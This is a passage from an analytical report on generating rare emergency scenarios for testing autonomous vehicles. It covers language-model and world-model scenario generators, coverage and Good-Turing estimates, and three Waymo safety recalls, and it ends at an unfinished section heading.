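This favours words that the report makes more likely. Suppose the model gives "two lanes" and "three lanes" a probability of 50% each with the report, but 20% and 80% without it. With α = 0.7, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the probability of "two lanes" rises to 73%.

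The method made the roads more accurate. The error in the number of junctions was 6.4%, compared with 20.2% for the same model without the diagram or the adjustment, but the error in the number of lanes was still 23.9%. Giving the model relevant documentation and code examples raised the share of scenarios that ran without manual correction from 51.4% to 77.5%.

Of the scenarios generated by Zhao and colleagues' system, 88.1% were critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for Omnitester, an earlier system using the same language model. However, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the file format. Their system scripts each vehicle's movements in OpenSCENARIO, while Omnitester gives the vehicles routes in the traffic simulator SUMO. Every report also describes a real crash, so an accurate reconstruction should nearly always be dangerous. The risk score measures how close the vehicles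 came to each other, not whether the simulation reproduced the reported crash.

The system also tends not to invent missing details. With complete reports, it produced a working scenario in 79.8% of cases. The rate fell to 66.1% without numbers such as speeds, and to 13.8% without essential facts such as who was travelling in which direction. When the input was little more than "a collision occurred", it produced a working scenario in only 4.6% of cases, and sometimes returned a message that the evidence was insufficient. Zhao and colleagues reasonably consider this safer than guessing. But it means the system supplies emergencies missing from driving recordings only if someone has already reported them.

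*Txt2Sce* (2025) goes a little further by converting accident reports into scenario files and then changing and recombining parts of them. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* suggests having language models write fictional failure reports where no real ones exist, but leaves this to future work. It also points out that in any such reconstruction, a tester cannot make the ego vehicle repeat what the vehicle in the report did, because the software under test controls how it moves.

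### Code that runs but leaves out the danger

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the conversion to code fails. They collected 123 written scenarios from UN vehicle regulations, NHTSA crash data and a CARLA competition. In one, the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary motorcycle, leaving the ego vehicle heading straight for it.

Gao and colleagues' system, Chat2Scenic, has a language model write the script one part at a time. At each step, the model receives the code it has already written and similar examples from a library. Gao and colleagues compared Chat2Scenic with ChatScene and with NL2Scenic, a system from *David vs. Goliath* (2025) that writes the whole script at once, using Gemini 3 Flash as the language model for all three. For the scripts that ran, a person scored how well each scene matched its description, using layers adapted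 from the six-layer model.

| System | Scripts that ran | Match with description: all layers | Match with description: road users and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 94 of 123 | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene | 37 of 123 | 37% | 8% |
| NL2Scenic | 20 of 123 | 67% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without guidance | 0 of 123 | | |

The last column matters most for emergencies, because the danger usually lies in what the road users do. A scene with the right road and weather but no motorcycle tests nothing unusual. If scripts that failed to run count as zero, Chat2Scenic averages about 44% for road users and objects, and ChatScene averages about 2%. ChatScene's low score is unsurprising, because it must choose from a fixed library of snippets, most of which were written for other situations.

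Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, report much better results. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had valid code and 91.5% matched the intended meaning. Their task was easier, though, because the input was a structured form derived from a hazard analysis, and the six scenario types they list are familiar, such as a sudden cut-in or a child running out between parked vehicles. Their model also wrote Python, which is far more common in training data than Scenic.

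Failed code is probably a temporary problem, since language models are quickly getting better at programming. In Gao and colleagues' tests, five smaller open models produced working scripts in less than 2% of cases, compared with 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. But better programming does not help if the simulator has no floodwater or hand signals. Zhao and colleagues report that their CARLA scenes lack traffic signs.

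### The World Line Divergence System

The World Line Divergence System, published by Hu and colleagues in May 2026, describes in words and pictures how an emergency might unfold, without converting it to code. A "world line" is one possible course of events.

The system starts with a collection of accidents from several fields and prompts a language model to suggest similar emergencies in the field of interest, such as driving. For instance, an accident in which smoke fills a mine might suggest smoke drifting across a motorway. This step is the most likely to produce emergencies missing from driving data.

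Next, the model writes several possible continuations of the emergency, called world lines. A setting called temperature controls how varied they are. In an urban rail example, a burning waste bin on an underground platform leads to seven world lines. In the mildest, staff put out the fire and service resumes. In the worst, the fire spreads and passengers are caught in a stampede during the evacuation.

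The system then checks the continuations in two ways:

- **Factual calibration** finds the most relevant fact in a knowledge base built from professional books and manuals, and scores how well the event agrees with it. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the event. This is meant to catch errors such as a car with 5% battery charge that can still drive 500 kilometres.
- **Logical calibration** judges whether each event can follow from the one before. If not, the model writes a new event. In one faulty example, staff begin evacuating a station after it has returned to normal service.

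Finally, the user chooses which continuation to pursue, partly to exclude errors the system missed. The system illustrates each event with a picture from its library, or generates a new one if none fits.

As Hu and colleagues' formulas define it, the logical check compares only neighbouring events. In their own example of a logical error, a car is on a motorway in the first step and reaches a pedestrian crossing in the fourth. The check could miss this contradiction if the second and third steps did not mention the road.

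The factual check against manuals may also exclude real emergencies, because people in them often do things that manuals forbid. Hu and colleagues praise the rail example because every step complies with safety regulations. A rule-based generator has the same weakness as the check if it allows pedestrians only on crossings.

### What the system's scores measure

For autonomous driving, 94.17% of the events were factually consistent and 93.33% of the steps from one event to the next were logically consistent, the best results in any of the ten fields. The system improved modestly on an unaided language model. GLM-4-Plus scored 89.19% and 87.50% by itself, and 93.75% and 91.17% as part of the system.

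Even this improvement is hard to interpret. The paper uses the same symbols for the checks that trigger a rewrite and for those that produce the final scores. If they are the same checks, the system is scored on tests that it has already revised its text to pass.

The scores also apply to single events and steps, and errors accumulate over a sequence. If each step had an independent 93.33% chance of being logical, all the steps would be logical in 81% of three-step sequences but only 50% of ten-step sequences. The true figure for long sequences is probably lower, because Hu and colleagues report that coherence falls as the number of steps grows.

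Experts gave the driving results 4.8 out of 5, the highest score for any field. There were 20 experts for ten fields, so perhaps only two judged driving. They rated the results on diversity, precision, rigour and feasibility. Full marks for diversity required the world lines to cover at least three levels of risk and two types of situation with several causes. A carefully written list of familiar accidents could meet this standard. The experts did not assess whether an ontology or a traffic model could have produced the same emergencies.

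The experiments show that checking a language model's text makes it more consistent, but they did not test any driving software on the emergencies. To settle whether the system supplies emergencies that rules and recordings lack, researchers would have to compare it with an ontology, a fitted traffic model and an adversarial search, giving each the same budget and counting how many of the emergencies in later crash records each had produced.

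### Does a higher temperature produce new events?

Hu and colleagues rely on temperature to introduce what they call controllable randomness. A language model gives every possible next word i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose the model is completing the sentence "On the flooded road, the car ahead suddenly ..." and has only three words to choose from:

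| Next word | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| braked | 98.8% | 90% | 73.3% |
| slowed | 1.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% |
| aquaplaned | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.4% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes aquaplaning 24 times as likely, which helps a tester with a limited budget. But most of the added variety in this example is in the wording. The probability of "braked" falls by almost 17 percentage points, and more than 14 of those go to "slowed", which describes nearly the same event.

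Temperature also does not change what the model can produce. Every word has a probability above zero at any positive temperature, so "aquaplaned" was already possible. In the terms used for other generators, temperature changes how often an event appears but leaves the support the same. (Many programs discard the least likely words before choosing, which does shrink the support.)

A high temperature makes the choice of every word more random, including words that have to be right. If each word in a 200-word description has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, the description has an 82% chance of being error-free. If a higher temperature raises the chance of error per word to 1%, the description's chance of being error-free falls to 13%. The more random the text, the more the system depends on the later checks. Hu and colleagues do not report how their results change with temperature, so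 it is unknown whether their temperature setting produced new kinds of emergency.

The variety of events is hard to measure even when a scenario runs in a simulator. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) scores how similar the scenarios' written descriptions are in meaning. By this measure, its generated scenarios were more varied than the real scenes they started from, scoring 0.81 to 0.88 for similarity, while the real scenes scored 0.92. Comparing meanings reduces the effect of wording, but it cannot show whether the simulated vehicles would behave differently.

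In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), a small language model controls two cars by choosing their speeds and their positions in a grid around the ego vehicle. A more capable model advises it when the search stops improving. In the faster of two set-ups, 91.1% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 52.4% for ChatScene and 77.7% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid.

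Ghazal and colleagues also counted distinct failures, treating two crashes as different if any car was in a different grid cell or speed band at any step. Their system found about 405 per run and ChatScene about 199, although the two systems were almost equal on a measure of how much each one's scenarios differed from one another. They conclude that ChatScene's varied language often produces similar behaviour.

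Their figures do not support this conclusion. Collisions made up 52.4% of ChatScene's scenarios and distinct failures 51.9%, so by their own measure nearly every ChatScene crash was different. ChatScene found fewer distinct failures because it caused fewer crashes. The measure is also so fine that changing one car's speed from 29 to 31 mph counts as a new failure. The low scores for road users and objects in Gao and colleagues' tests are better evidence that differences between descriptions are lost in the code.

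The more capable model's advice may not have helped much either. Ghazal and colleagues point out that scenarios written after its advice accounted for 77% of the collisions in the faster set-up, but they made up 78% of all the scenarios. They also caused collisions slightly less often than scenarios written without advice (90.8% against 92.6%).

Restricting a language model to a grid makes its output reliable but removes the main reason for using one. Even if the model can describe floods and police officers, in this system it can only move two cars around a third, which makes it another method of adversarial search.

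### Physically possible and useful crashes

Zhou and colleagues see a risk that language models, like diffusion models, will produce scenarios that read well but are impossible to drive. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and identified 27 limitations. Common ones include poor results on specialised tasks and on situations that are underrepresented in the data. The latter is a particular problem here because rare emergencies are underrepresented almost by definition.

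Other crashes are possible but unavoidable. Ghazal and colleagues called a crash avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. Like ScenePilot's feasibility score, this standard allows no reaction time, so it probably counts too many crashes as avoidable. When CARLA's autopilot drove at up to 60 mph, 39.8% of their system's crashes met the standard, compared with 23.6% of ChatScene's. At about 48 mph, the figures were 80.3% and 78.7%. Most of the difference disappeared at the lower speed, which suggests that avoidability depends at least as much on the ego vehicle's speed as on the generator.

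One solution, used in *KG-ASG*, is to let the language model choose the danger and leave the driving to another model. Wang and colleagues also do this in *Learning from Risk*, where the language model adjusts how strongly the search favours small gaps, sharp turns or a short time to collision. They do so because, they say, language models used alone often produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour in dense traffic.

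This division makes the movements more realistic, but it brings back some of the limits of recordings. If the traffic model's training data include no aquaplaning vehicles, it may not produce a realistic skid even when the language model specifies more risk. The language model would suggest that the road might be flooded, and an engineer would have to add the physics of a wet road, just as for a rule-based generator.

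Language models also do not provide reliable frequencies. Hu and colleagues had people label the probability and severity of world lines in 4,300 examples, and trained a smaller model to estimate both for new ones, but these labels are judgements rather than counts of what happens on the road. A language model's own probabilities are not reliable either, because they reflect how often people write about something, and people write far more about crashes than about uneventful journeys. A tester who wanted to use a language model's suggestions in estimating a crash rate would still need to find out how often each one happens, for example from crash records, as TeraSim does for its adversities.

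## Do world models escape the limits of recorded driving?

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop and how an action will change it. A driving world model predicts sensor data, such as the next camera image or lidar (laser distance) scan. It can therefore test a complete driving system, including the software that recognises objects, whereas most traffic models only move vehicles around a map. It can also learn from non-driving videos, which show floods, fires and animals missing from a company's own recordings.

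Developers have used world models to make convincing pictures of emergencies that their cars have never encountered. It is harder to show that a driving system that fails in simulation would also fail on the road.

### How a world model runs a test

Many world models generate one frame at a time. At each step, the network estimates the probability of every possible next frame:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ, c)

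Here xₜ is the sensor data at time t, aₜ is the ego vehicle's action, such as braking, and c is an instruction, such as "heavy snow". The simulator draws a frame and passes it to the driving software, which responds with an action. The new frame and the action then go back into the network to produce the next frame.

A network that learns only from a company's recordings has the same gaps as other models fitted to recorded driving. Yang, Chitta and colleagues report in *ReSim* that world models trained only on expert driving struggle to represent hazardous behaviour. This limits how well they can simulate the ego vehicle as well as other road users. If the software under test steers towards a parked truck, the network has to show a collision, even though its training data contain few or no examples of one. Zeng and Dong list the spontaneous disappearance of objects as one of the faults of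 long simulations. If the truck disappeared just before impact, the test would record no crash.

General video can fill some of these gaps. A network trained on both wildlife films and driving recordings may be able to generate video of an elephant in a street. People also choose what to film and share, so a single tornado may appear in thousands of clips. This makes rare events easier to learn, but their share of the training videos can't be used to estimate how often a car will encounter them.

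### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's world model, introduced in February (Waymo, 2026), builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo argues that most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own road data, while Genie 3 first learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained the network further to also produce lidar data like that from its own sensors.

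Engineers can control the simulation by supplying driving actions or by changing the scene's layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also write a prompt to change the weather or the time of day, or to describe an entirely new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received. Waymo considers this the most realistic use because the footage is real.

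The demonstrations include a tornado, a raging fire, a truck blocking the road while facing the wrong way, a car with furniture balanced on its roof, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. An engineer only has to describe the flooded street to the model, whereas a rule-based generator would need someone to build the water and furniture first. The clips are good evidence that the model can depict events missing from Waymo's recordings.

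They are not measurements, however. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Waymo does mention billions of miles of virtual driving, but that total covers its simulations in general, and the company does not specify how many used the new model.

### Baidu's Apollo World

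Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go driverless taxis, unveiled Apollo World in Shenzhen on 3 November 2026. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that Baidu trained it on more than a billion frames. Apollo World generates camera images and lidar data, and its simulated cars and pedestrians react to the ego vehicle.

*AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes a world model that receives the current scene and the ego vehicle's steering, throttle and brake signals, and generates the next state of the traffic. In one example, a neighbouring car can merge if the ego vehicle takes an elevated road, but may stop and wait if the ego vehicle stays at ground level. Engineers can make the traffic denser or the other drivers more aggressive, replace the scenery with a desert, a tunnel or a snowy forest, and have several virtual taxis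 complete whole journeys at the same time.

*Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) reports that Baidu already uses the system to test Apollo Go and says it simulates up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, though 机器之心 attributes that figure to industry analysts. The hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's calculation cover almost exactly the same distance each day, so the simulation would also take about twelve years unless engineers steer it towards dangerous situations.

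The simulation could still reduce routine road testing. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the head of Baidu's world-model team says each new software version is tested on the road for more than 700,000 kilometres on average. A version carries passengers only after covering that distance with a safety operator and no dangerous situations. By the mileage formula, this shows with 95% confidence that such situations arise less than once every 234,000 kilometres. Apollo World could simulate the same distance in a week, but the result would be as informative only if the simulated traffic were accurate. Sia gives no figures for the simulation's accuracy.

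Baidu also says that Apollo World can generate scenarios that its cars have not yet encountered on real roads, though Sia gives no example of one. Baidu needs invented events less than most companies do, because its Apollo Go fleet has driven more than 350 million kilometres (about 217 million miles). If Baidu had kept and searched recordings of all that driving, it would have an 89% chance of finding an event that happens once in 100 million miles, but it would find only about two examples on average.

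### What a realistic video leaves open

A generated video can look right even when its physics is wrong. Murky floodwater looks much the same at 10 centimetres deep, when a car can drive through it, as at 60, when the car may float. On snow, the error would be in the stopping distance. A car travelling at 15 m/s stops in 14 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, but needs 56 metres if it manages only 2 m/s² on snow. 机器之心 reports that when engineers change the scenery in Apollo World, the surroundings, light, weather and sensor signals change too, but it does not mention grip. If snow changed only the picture, a car driving too fast for a real snowy road would still stop in time in the simulation. Baidu does list physical accuracy among the criteria it proposes for judging world models.

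In long simulations, accumulating errors also affect the sensor data. Zeng and Dong report blurred images and scenes that are inconsistent between cameras. To have a 90% chance of completing a ten-second scenario without a serious error, a simulator that generates ten frames a second can make at most one such error in about 950 frames on average. Whole journeys are a much harder test of a world model than short clips, since the limit for a 20-minute taxi ride is one error in about 114,000 frames.

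Generated road users may also react in ways that real people would not. Li and colleagues object that generated images and videos lack physical interaction and do not readily support closed-loop simulation. This criticism is fair for programs that only make videos, but it no longer applies to world models that respond to the ego vehicle's actions. It is still unclear whether those responses are correct. For example, Waymo wants to use its model to find out whether its software could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way to another driver. The recording cannot settle this, because it does not show what the other driver would have done.

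An invented example shows how a model could get the answer wrong. Suppose a company records 1,000 encounters in a narrow street. In 500 of them, the oncoming driver nods and stops, and the recorded car goes first. In the rest, the recorded car waits. If the nod is too small to show up in the images, the network will learn that going first makes other drivers stop. New software that always went first would then look safe in simulation, but on the road half the oncoming drivers would not be expecting it. Baidu's list of criteria includes "causality", but this means only that the model predicts the future from the past, which would not prevent this mistake.

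The generated data for each sensor has to match the data for the other sensors as well as the scene. If the generated camera image puts a car 20 metres away and the generated lidar puts it at 25, the driving software receives contradictory data that working sensors would seldom produce, and may fail for that reason alone. Waymo's simulated elephant is particularly hard to check. Waymo says that Genie 3 lets it explore situations its fleet never directly observed, so it has no lidar recordings of its own from those situations to compare with the generated data.

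World models also do not provide the real-world frequency of events. How often tornadoes appear in a test suite, for example, depends on how often the engineer requests them. Importance sampling can correct for this only if the real frequency is known from another source.

### When guidance finds only one kind of danger

Instead of describing each emergency, engineers can guide a generator towards danger, as DiffScene does. Zeng and Dong warn that guidance may "collapse onto a narrow subset of corner cases". They are discussing a diffusion model that generates trajectories rather than video, and they give no measurements of the effect. But the arithmetic is similar for any generator guided by a score. To a first approximation, guidance of strength w changes the probability p of each kind of scene so that

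guided probability ∝ p · exp(w · danger)

The table applies this to three kinds of scene, using invented probabilities and scores. The score depends on how fast the road users approach each other, so the scene with the child scores lowest.

| Scene | Danger score | No guidance | w = 10 | w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late cut-in at high speed | 0.8 | 60% | 84% | 97.6% |
| Driver runs a red light | 0.7 | 30% | 15% | 2.4% |
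| Child runs into the road | 0.5 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.002% |

With strong guidance, nearly every scene is a cut-in, and a tester would have to generate about 50,000 scenes to get one with a child. An engineer can avoid this by prompting the model for a scene with a child. But then the emergencies tested depend on what the engineer thinks of, as they do with an ontology.

Zeng and Dong also point out that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the range of rare events a set of synthetic data covers, or to test whether such data are plausible or make driving safer. They propose several new measures. One takes a score for the accuracy of the model's predictions and subtracts a safety score based on collisions in closed-loop simulation. A large difference would indicate that the model predicts accurately but that vehicles often crash when driven in it. However, the driving software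 could also cause the crashes, and the measure does not count how many kinds of emergency the model can produce.

### Comparing generated and real sensor data

Researchers can check generated sensor data by giving the same driving software real and simulated versions of the same scene. *RealEngine* (2025) did this with scenes from Navsim, a benchmark built on recorded driving, and calculated

gap = |real score − simulated score| / max(real score, simulated score)

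where the score rates the quality of the software's planned path. The gap was about 1%. This is encouraging, but similar average scores can conceal different failures. If the software failed in 10 of 100 real scenes and in 10 entirely different simulated ones, the two averages could still be equal.

The test was also open-loop, so the software's plans did not affect what happened next. Such tests can miss large differences in driving ability. Zeng and Dong cite research in which driving models with similar open-loop errors had success rates from 20% to 100% in closed-loop tests of complex city scenarios. *Drive&Gen* (2025), which evaluates video generators and driving software together, notes continuing concerns about the validity of closed-loop simulators and the realism of their sensor data.

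*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) runs driving software inside a world model that generates the front-camera view, starting 1.2 seconds before each of 90 test events. On real frames, the researchers compared the software's plans from the original images with its plans from the simulation's images. The positions planned for four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

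A second check replayed the human driver's recorded path in the simulation, and the path completed all 90 events. By the same reasoning as the mileage formula, this shows with 95% confidence that the simulation causes a sound drive to fail in less than about 3.3% of such events. Both checks suggest that the images are good enough for this software in these scenes, but neither tests how other road users respond, because the other road users follow their recorded paths. The 1% of frames with a different decision could also matter a great deal if they cluster just before a crash.

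The carmaker Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving software in a closed-loop world model and in real vehicles, looking at faults such as hazardous lane changes and late braking. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the versions ranked the same way in both. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The minus sign presumably means that a high value is good on one scale and bad on the other.

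With only six versions, these correlations are very uncertain. Ignoring the sign, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and from 0.09 to 0.98 for late braking. The ranking is stronger evidence, since two random orderings of six versions would match only one time in 720. A developer could reasonably use such a simulation to choose between versions. But a correct ranking does not show that the versions fail in the same situations, or at the same rate, in simulation as on the road. These faults are also far more common than a rare emergency.

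None of these figures compares a system's failures in generated emergencies with its failures in matching real ones. Engineers could make that comparison for emergencies they can stage safely. For instance, they could pull a child-sized dummy from behind a parked van on a test track, recreate the scene in the world model, and check whether the software brakes in time in both. They couldn't realistically stage a tornado, so for the events least like anything recorded, they would have to assume that the world model is as accurate as it was in the track tests.

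## How can testers tell which emergencies their scenarios still miss?

Track tests can check only the emergencies that someone thought to stage. To look for the others, testers can measure how much of a written list their scenarios cover, estimate from recordings how often something new turns up, or study the failures of vehicles already in service. Coverage is the easiest to measure, but testers can't use it to find events missing from the list.

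### Full coverage of an incomplete list

Chandra Shekar and Arab measured coverage for scenarios in which a pedestrian or cyclist crosses the ego vehicle's path. They divided five parameters into steps: 7 speeds for the ego vehicle, 5 for the pedestrian or cyclist, 8 angles of approach, 9 starting distances and 6 moments of appearance. A parameter's coverage is the share of its steps that occur in at least one test, and the overall score is the average of the five. They ran more than 1,000 tests, which included every step, so the score was 100%.

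Nine tests could have earned the same score, because no parameter has more than nine steps. The steps allow 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, of which 1,000 tests cover at most 6.6%. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical. That figure is more useful, but it leaves out any critical combinations they did not identify. Darkness, rain and a second pedestrian are not among the five parameters, so a suite can score 100% without including any of them. Combinatorial suites can also miss conditions outside their chosen parameters.

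The score also depends on how finely the list divides up traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the extreme example of a list with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, which almost any database would cover. The paper distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is roughly whether the list itself is sufficient, and leaves how to measure completeness to future research.

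### Estimating how often something new will turn up

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next event will be of a type nobody has seen yet. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If analysts sort 10,000 dangerous events from a fleet's log into types, and 60 types occur only once, the estimate is 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%, or about one new type in every 167 events.

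This works because an event picked at random from the log has a 60 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its type, in which case the other 9,999 events include no example of it. The next event on the road has almost the same chance of being a type missing from the log, provided that it comes from the same kind of traffic.

An earlier example had 1,000 kinds of emergency, each happening once in 100 million miles. A recording of 10 million miles would contain about 100 emergencies, and about 90 of them would be the only one of their kind in the recording. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore about 90%, which matches the true chance that the next emergency is of a new kind. The analyst can calculate this estimate without knowing that there are 1,000 kinds.

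*Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a work on how computers analyse sentences, gives the general formula. If Nᵣ is the number of types seen r times, then a type seen r times should count as if it had occurred r* times:

r* = (r + 1) · Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ

Multiplying by Nᵣ and dividing by the number of events N gives the share of future events that will belong to types seen r times:

share = (r + 1) · Nᵣ₊₁ / N

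With r = 0, this is the estimate for unseen types, and with r = 1, it is 2N₂/N, the estimate for types seen once. If 30 types in the log occur twice, types seen only once will make up another 0.6% of future events. The second estimate matters because one example is rarely enough to build good tests from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning systems in general. It sets a minimum number of examples for each situation and estimates how much of a system's future use will involve situations with fewer.

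The estimate depends heavily on how analysts define a type. If they sort the 10,000 events into "collisions" and "near misses", no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If they record every speed to the nearest centimetre per second, nearly every event is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. Analysts therefore need to define the types before counting, at a level of detail where two events of the same type would need the same test.

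Good-Turing estimates also require events to be independent, but traffic events often come in clusters. If one badly marked road closure confuses seven robotaxis in a night, the log has seven events of that type instead of one. The type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate comes out too low. *Forking* (2026), a study of how language models learn, found a similar problem in written text. Its Good-Turing estimates of the share of new word sequences were 86% to 94% of the measured values, partly because words in real text do not occur independently.

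The estimate also gives harmless and deadly new events equal weight. Suppose the fleet has one dangerous event every 1,000 miles. If 0.6% of these are of new types, it would meet six such events per million miles. They might cause no crashes if they all involved plastic bags, but if every one ended in a crash, they alone would cause twice as many as the total for human drivers in Michigan's records, 3.00 per million miles.

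This uncertainty also affects any crash rate that testers calculate from scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the failure rate as the chance of failing a scenario drawn at random from real operation, and calculates it by adding the contributions of the logical scenarios. The sum is correct only if the logical scenarios include everything that happens in real operation. If they leave out a share u of it, the true failure rate can exceed the calculated one by up to u.

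Testers can apply the same estimate to simulated crashes to judge whether an adversarial search is running out of new kinds of crash. But the estimate only predicts what the search would find if it continued. If the scenario generator cannot produce floods, the estimate will not account for them.

### Choosing 118 tests from 56,000 recordings

An unusual event in a recording may still be left out of the tests, because rebuilding each event on a track or in a detailed simulator is expensive. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of test cases that would include the unusual ones and still represent ordinary driving.

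They took about 300,000 random 15-second stretches of normal driving, along with the more serious crashes, from SHRP 2, the large American recording project. After removing cases with missing data, very slow driving or no other vehicle within 60 metres, they had 55,920 normal stretches and 90 crashes. They described each case with 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

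Kernel Test Case Sampling has two steps. First, a neural network rates how much each case would add to the variety of the selection, and a program draws cases at random according to these ratings. Second, the program weights the selected cases so that together they resemble the full set of recordings. As in importance sampling, unusual cases are heavily overrepresented but mostly carry small weights.

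Qian and colleagues used 118 tests, which is half the square root of the number of recordings. The table compares their selection with three others of the same size. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Similarity of the selected cases to each other | Mismatch with all recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel Test Case Sampling | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| Minimum energy design | 0.034 | 0.318 |
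| MMD-Critic | 0.223 | 0.038 |
| Random choice | 0.391 | 0.006 |

Minimum energy design picked almost only unusual cases, while random selection picked almost none. The new method took 77 of its 118 cases from the most unusual 1% of recordings and included the six most extreme. Its weighted selection still matched the recordings fairly well.

Testers can also use the weights to estimate a crash rate. Qian and colleagues did not run a driving system, but they calculated the risk that different test results would imply. A system that failed five tests with large weights would be about 14 times as dangerous as human drivers (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 29.5), while one that failed five with tiny weights would have a ten-thousandth of the human risk. As a check, they scored the SHRP 2 drivers, who should get exactly 1. The result was 1.18 (interval 0.44 to 3.14).

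The check gave the expected result, but the interval is too wide for most safety decisions, since it includes both half and three times the human risk. For a system that passes all 118 tests, the formula estimates a crash rate of zero but cannot give an interval, because the calculation uses the estimate's logarithm and zero has none.

The selection can include only what is in the pool. Qian and colleagues left out single-vehicle crashes, partly because the radar data are not useful when no other vehicle is present, and partly because they attribute most such crashes to human errors that automated systems avoid. None of the 48 numbers describes water, road signs or traffic cones. "Coverage" here therefore refers only to unusual movements among other vehicles, which were not the subject of two of Waymo's recent recalls.

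### Three Waymo recalls

US companies must report safety defects to the regulator NHTSA, and robotaxi companies usually fix them with new software. Waymo's reports on three recalls between December 2025 and July 2026 help show whether missed emergencies are ones nobody imagined, ones nobody recorded, or known situations the software mishandled.

The school-bus recall has the clearest explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, but sometimes set off again too early. The software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo had anticipated the situation, since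 two features of the software dealt with school buses, but the update disrupted how those features worked together.

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. Waymo had clearly considered floods, because the car could detect them and the company had published a simulated drive through a flooded suburban street two months earlier.

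It is less clear why the car did not stop, because the report's field for the cause is empty. The car may have misjudged the depth, or its designers may have considered stopping on a fast road too dangerous. Waymo may also have tested floods and fast roads separately but never together. It has not disclosed which flood tests it had run or whether it had recordings of similar floods. In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

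The third recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, because in the first the car detects the construction zone but responds to it badly.

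| Recall | Vehicles | Had someone imagined it? | Had someone recorded it? | Did the software handle it wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, after an update |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Floods, yes; floods on fast roads, unknown | Unknown | Yes, although it detected the water |
| Freeway construction | 3,871 | Construction zones, yes; these layouts, unknown | Construction zones, almost certainly; these layouts, unknown | Yes, but it may not have recognised the zone |

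Someone could have described each of the three situations beforehand. An ontology could include all of them, and the six-layer model has a separate layer for temporary changes such as roadworks. But three recalls are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of serious failures, as many as 63% of such failures could still involve situations that nobody could have described beforehand. At that rate, a sample of three would have a 5% chance of including none of them (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

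The recalls show that having a scenario is not enough. A school-bus test protects passengers only if engineers repeat it after every update and run it long enough for the waiting car to start moving again. A flood test needs a clear standard for passing, because a car may slow down in response to the water and still drive into it.

### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

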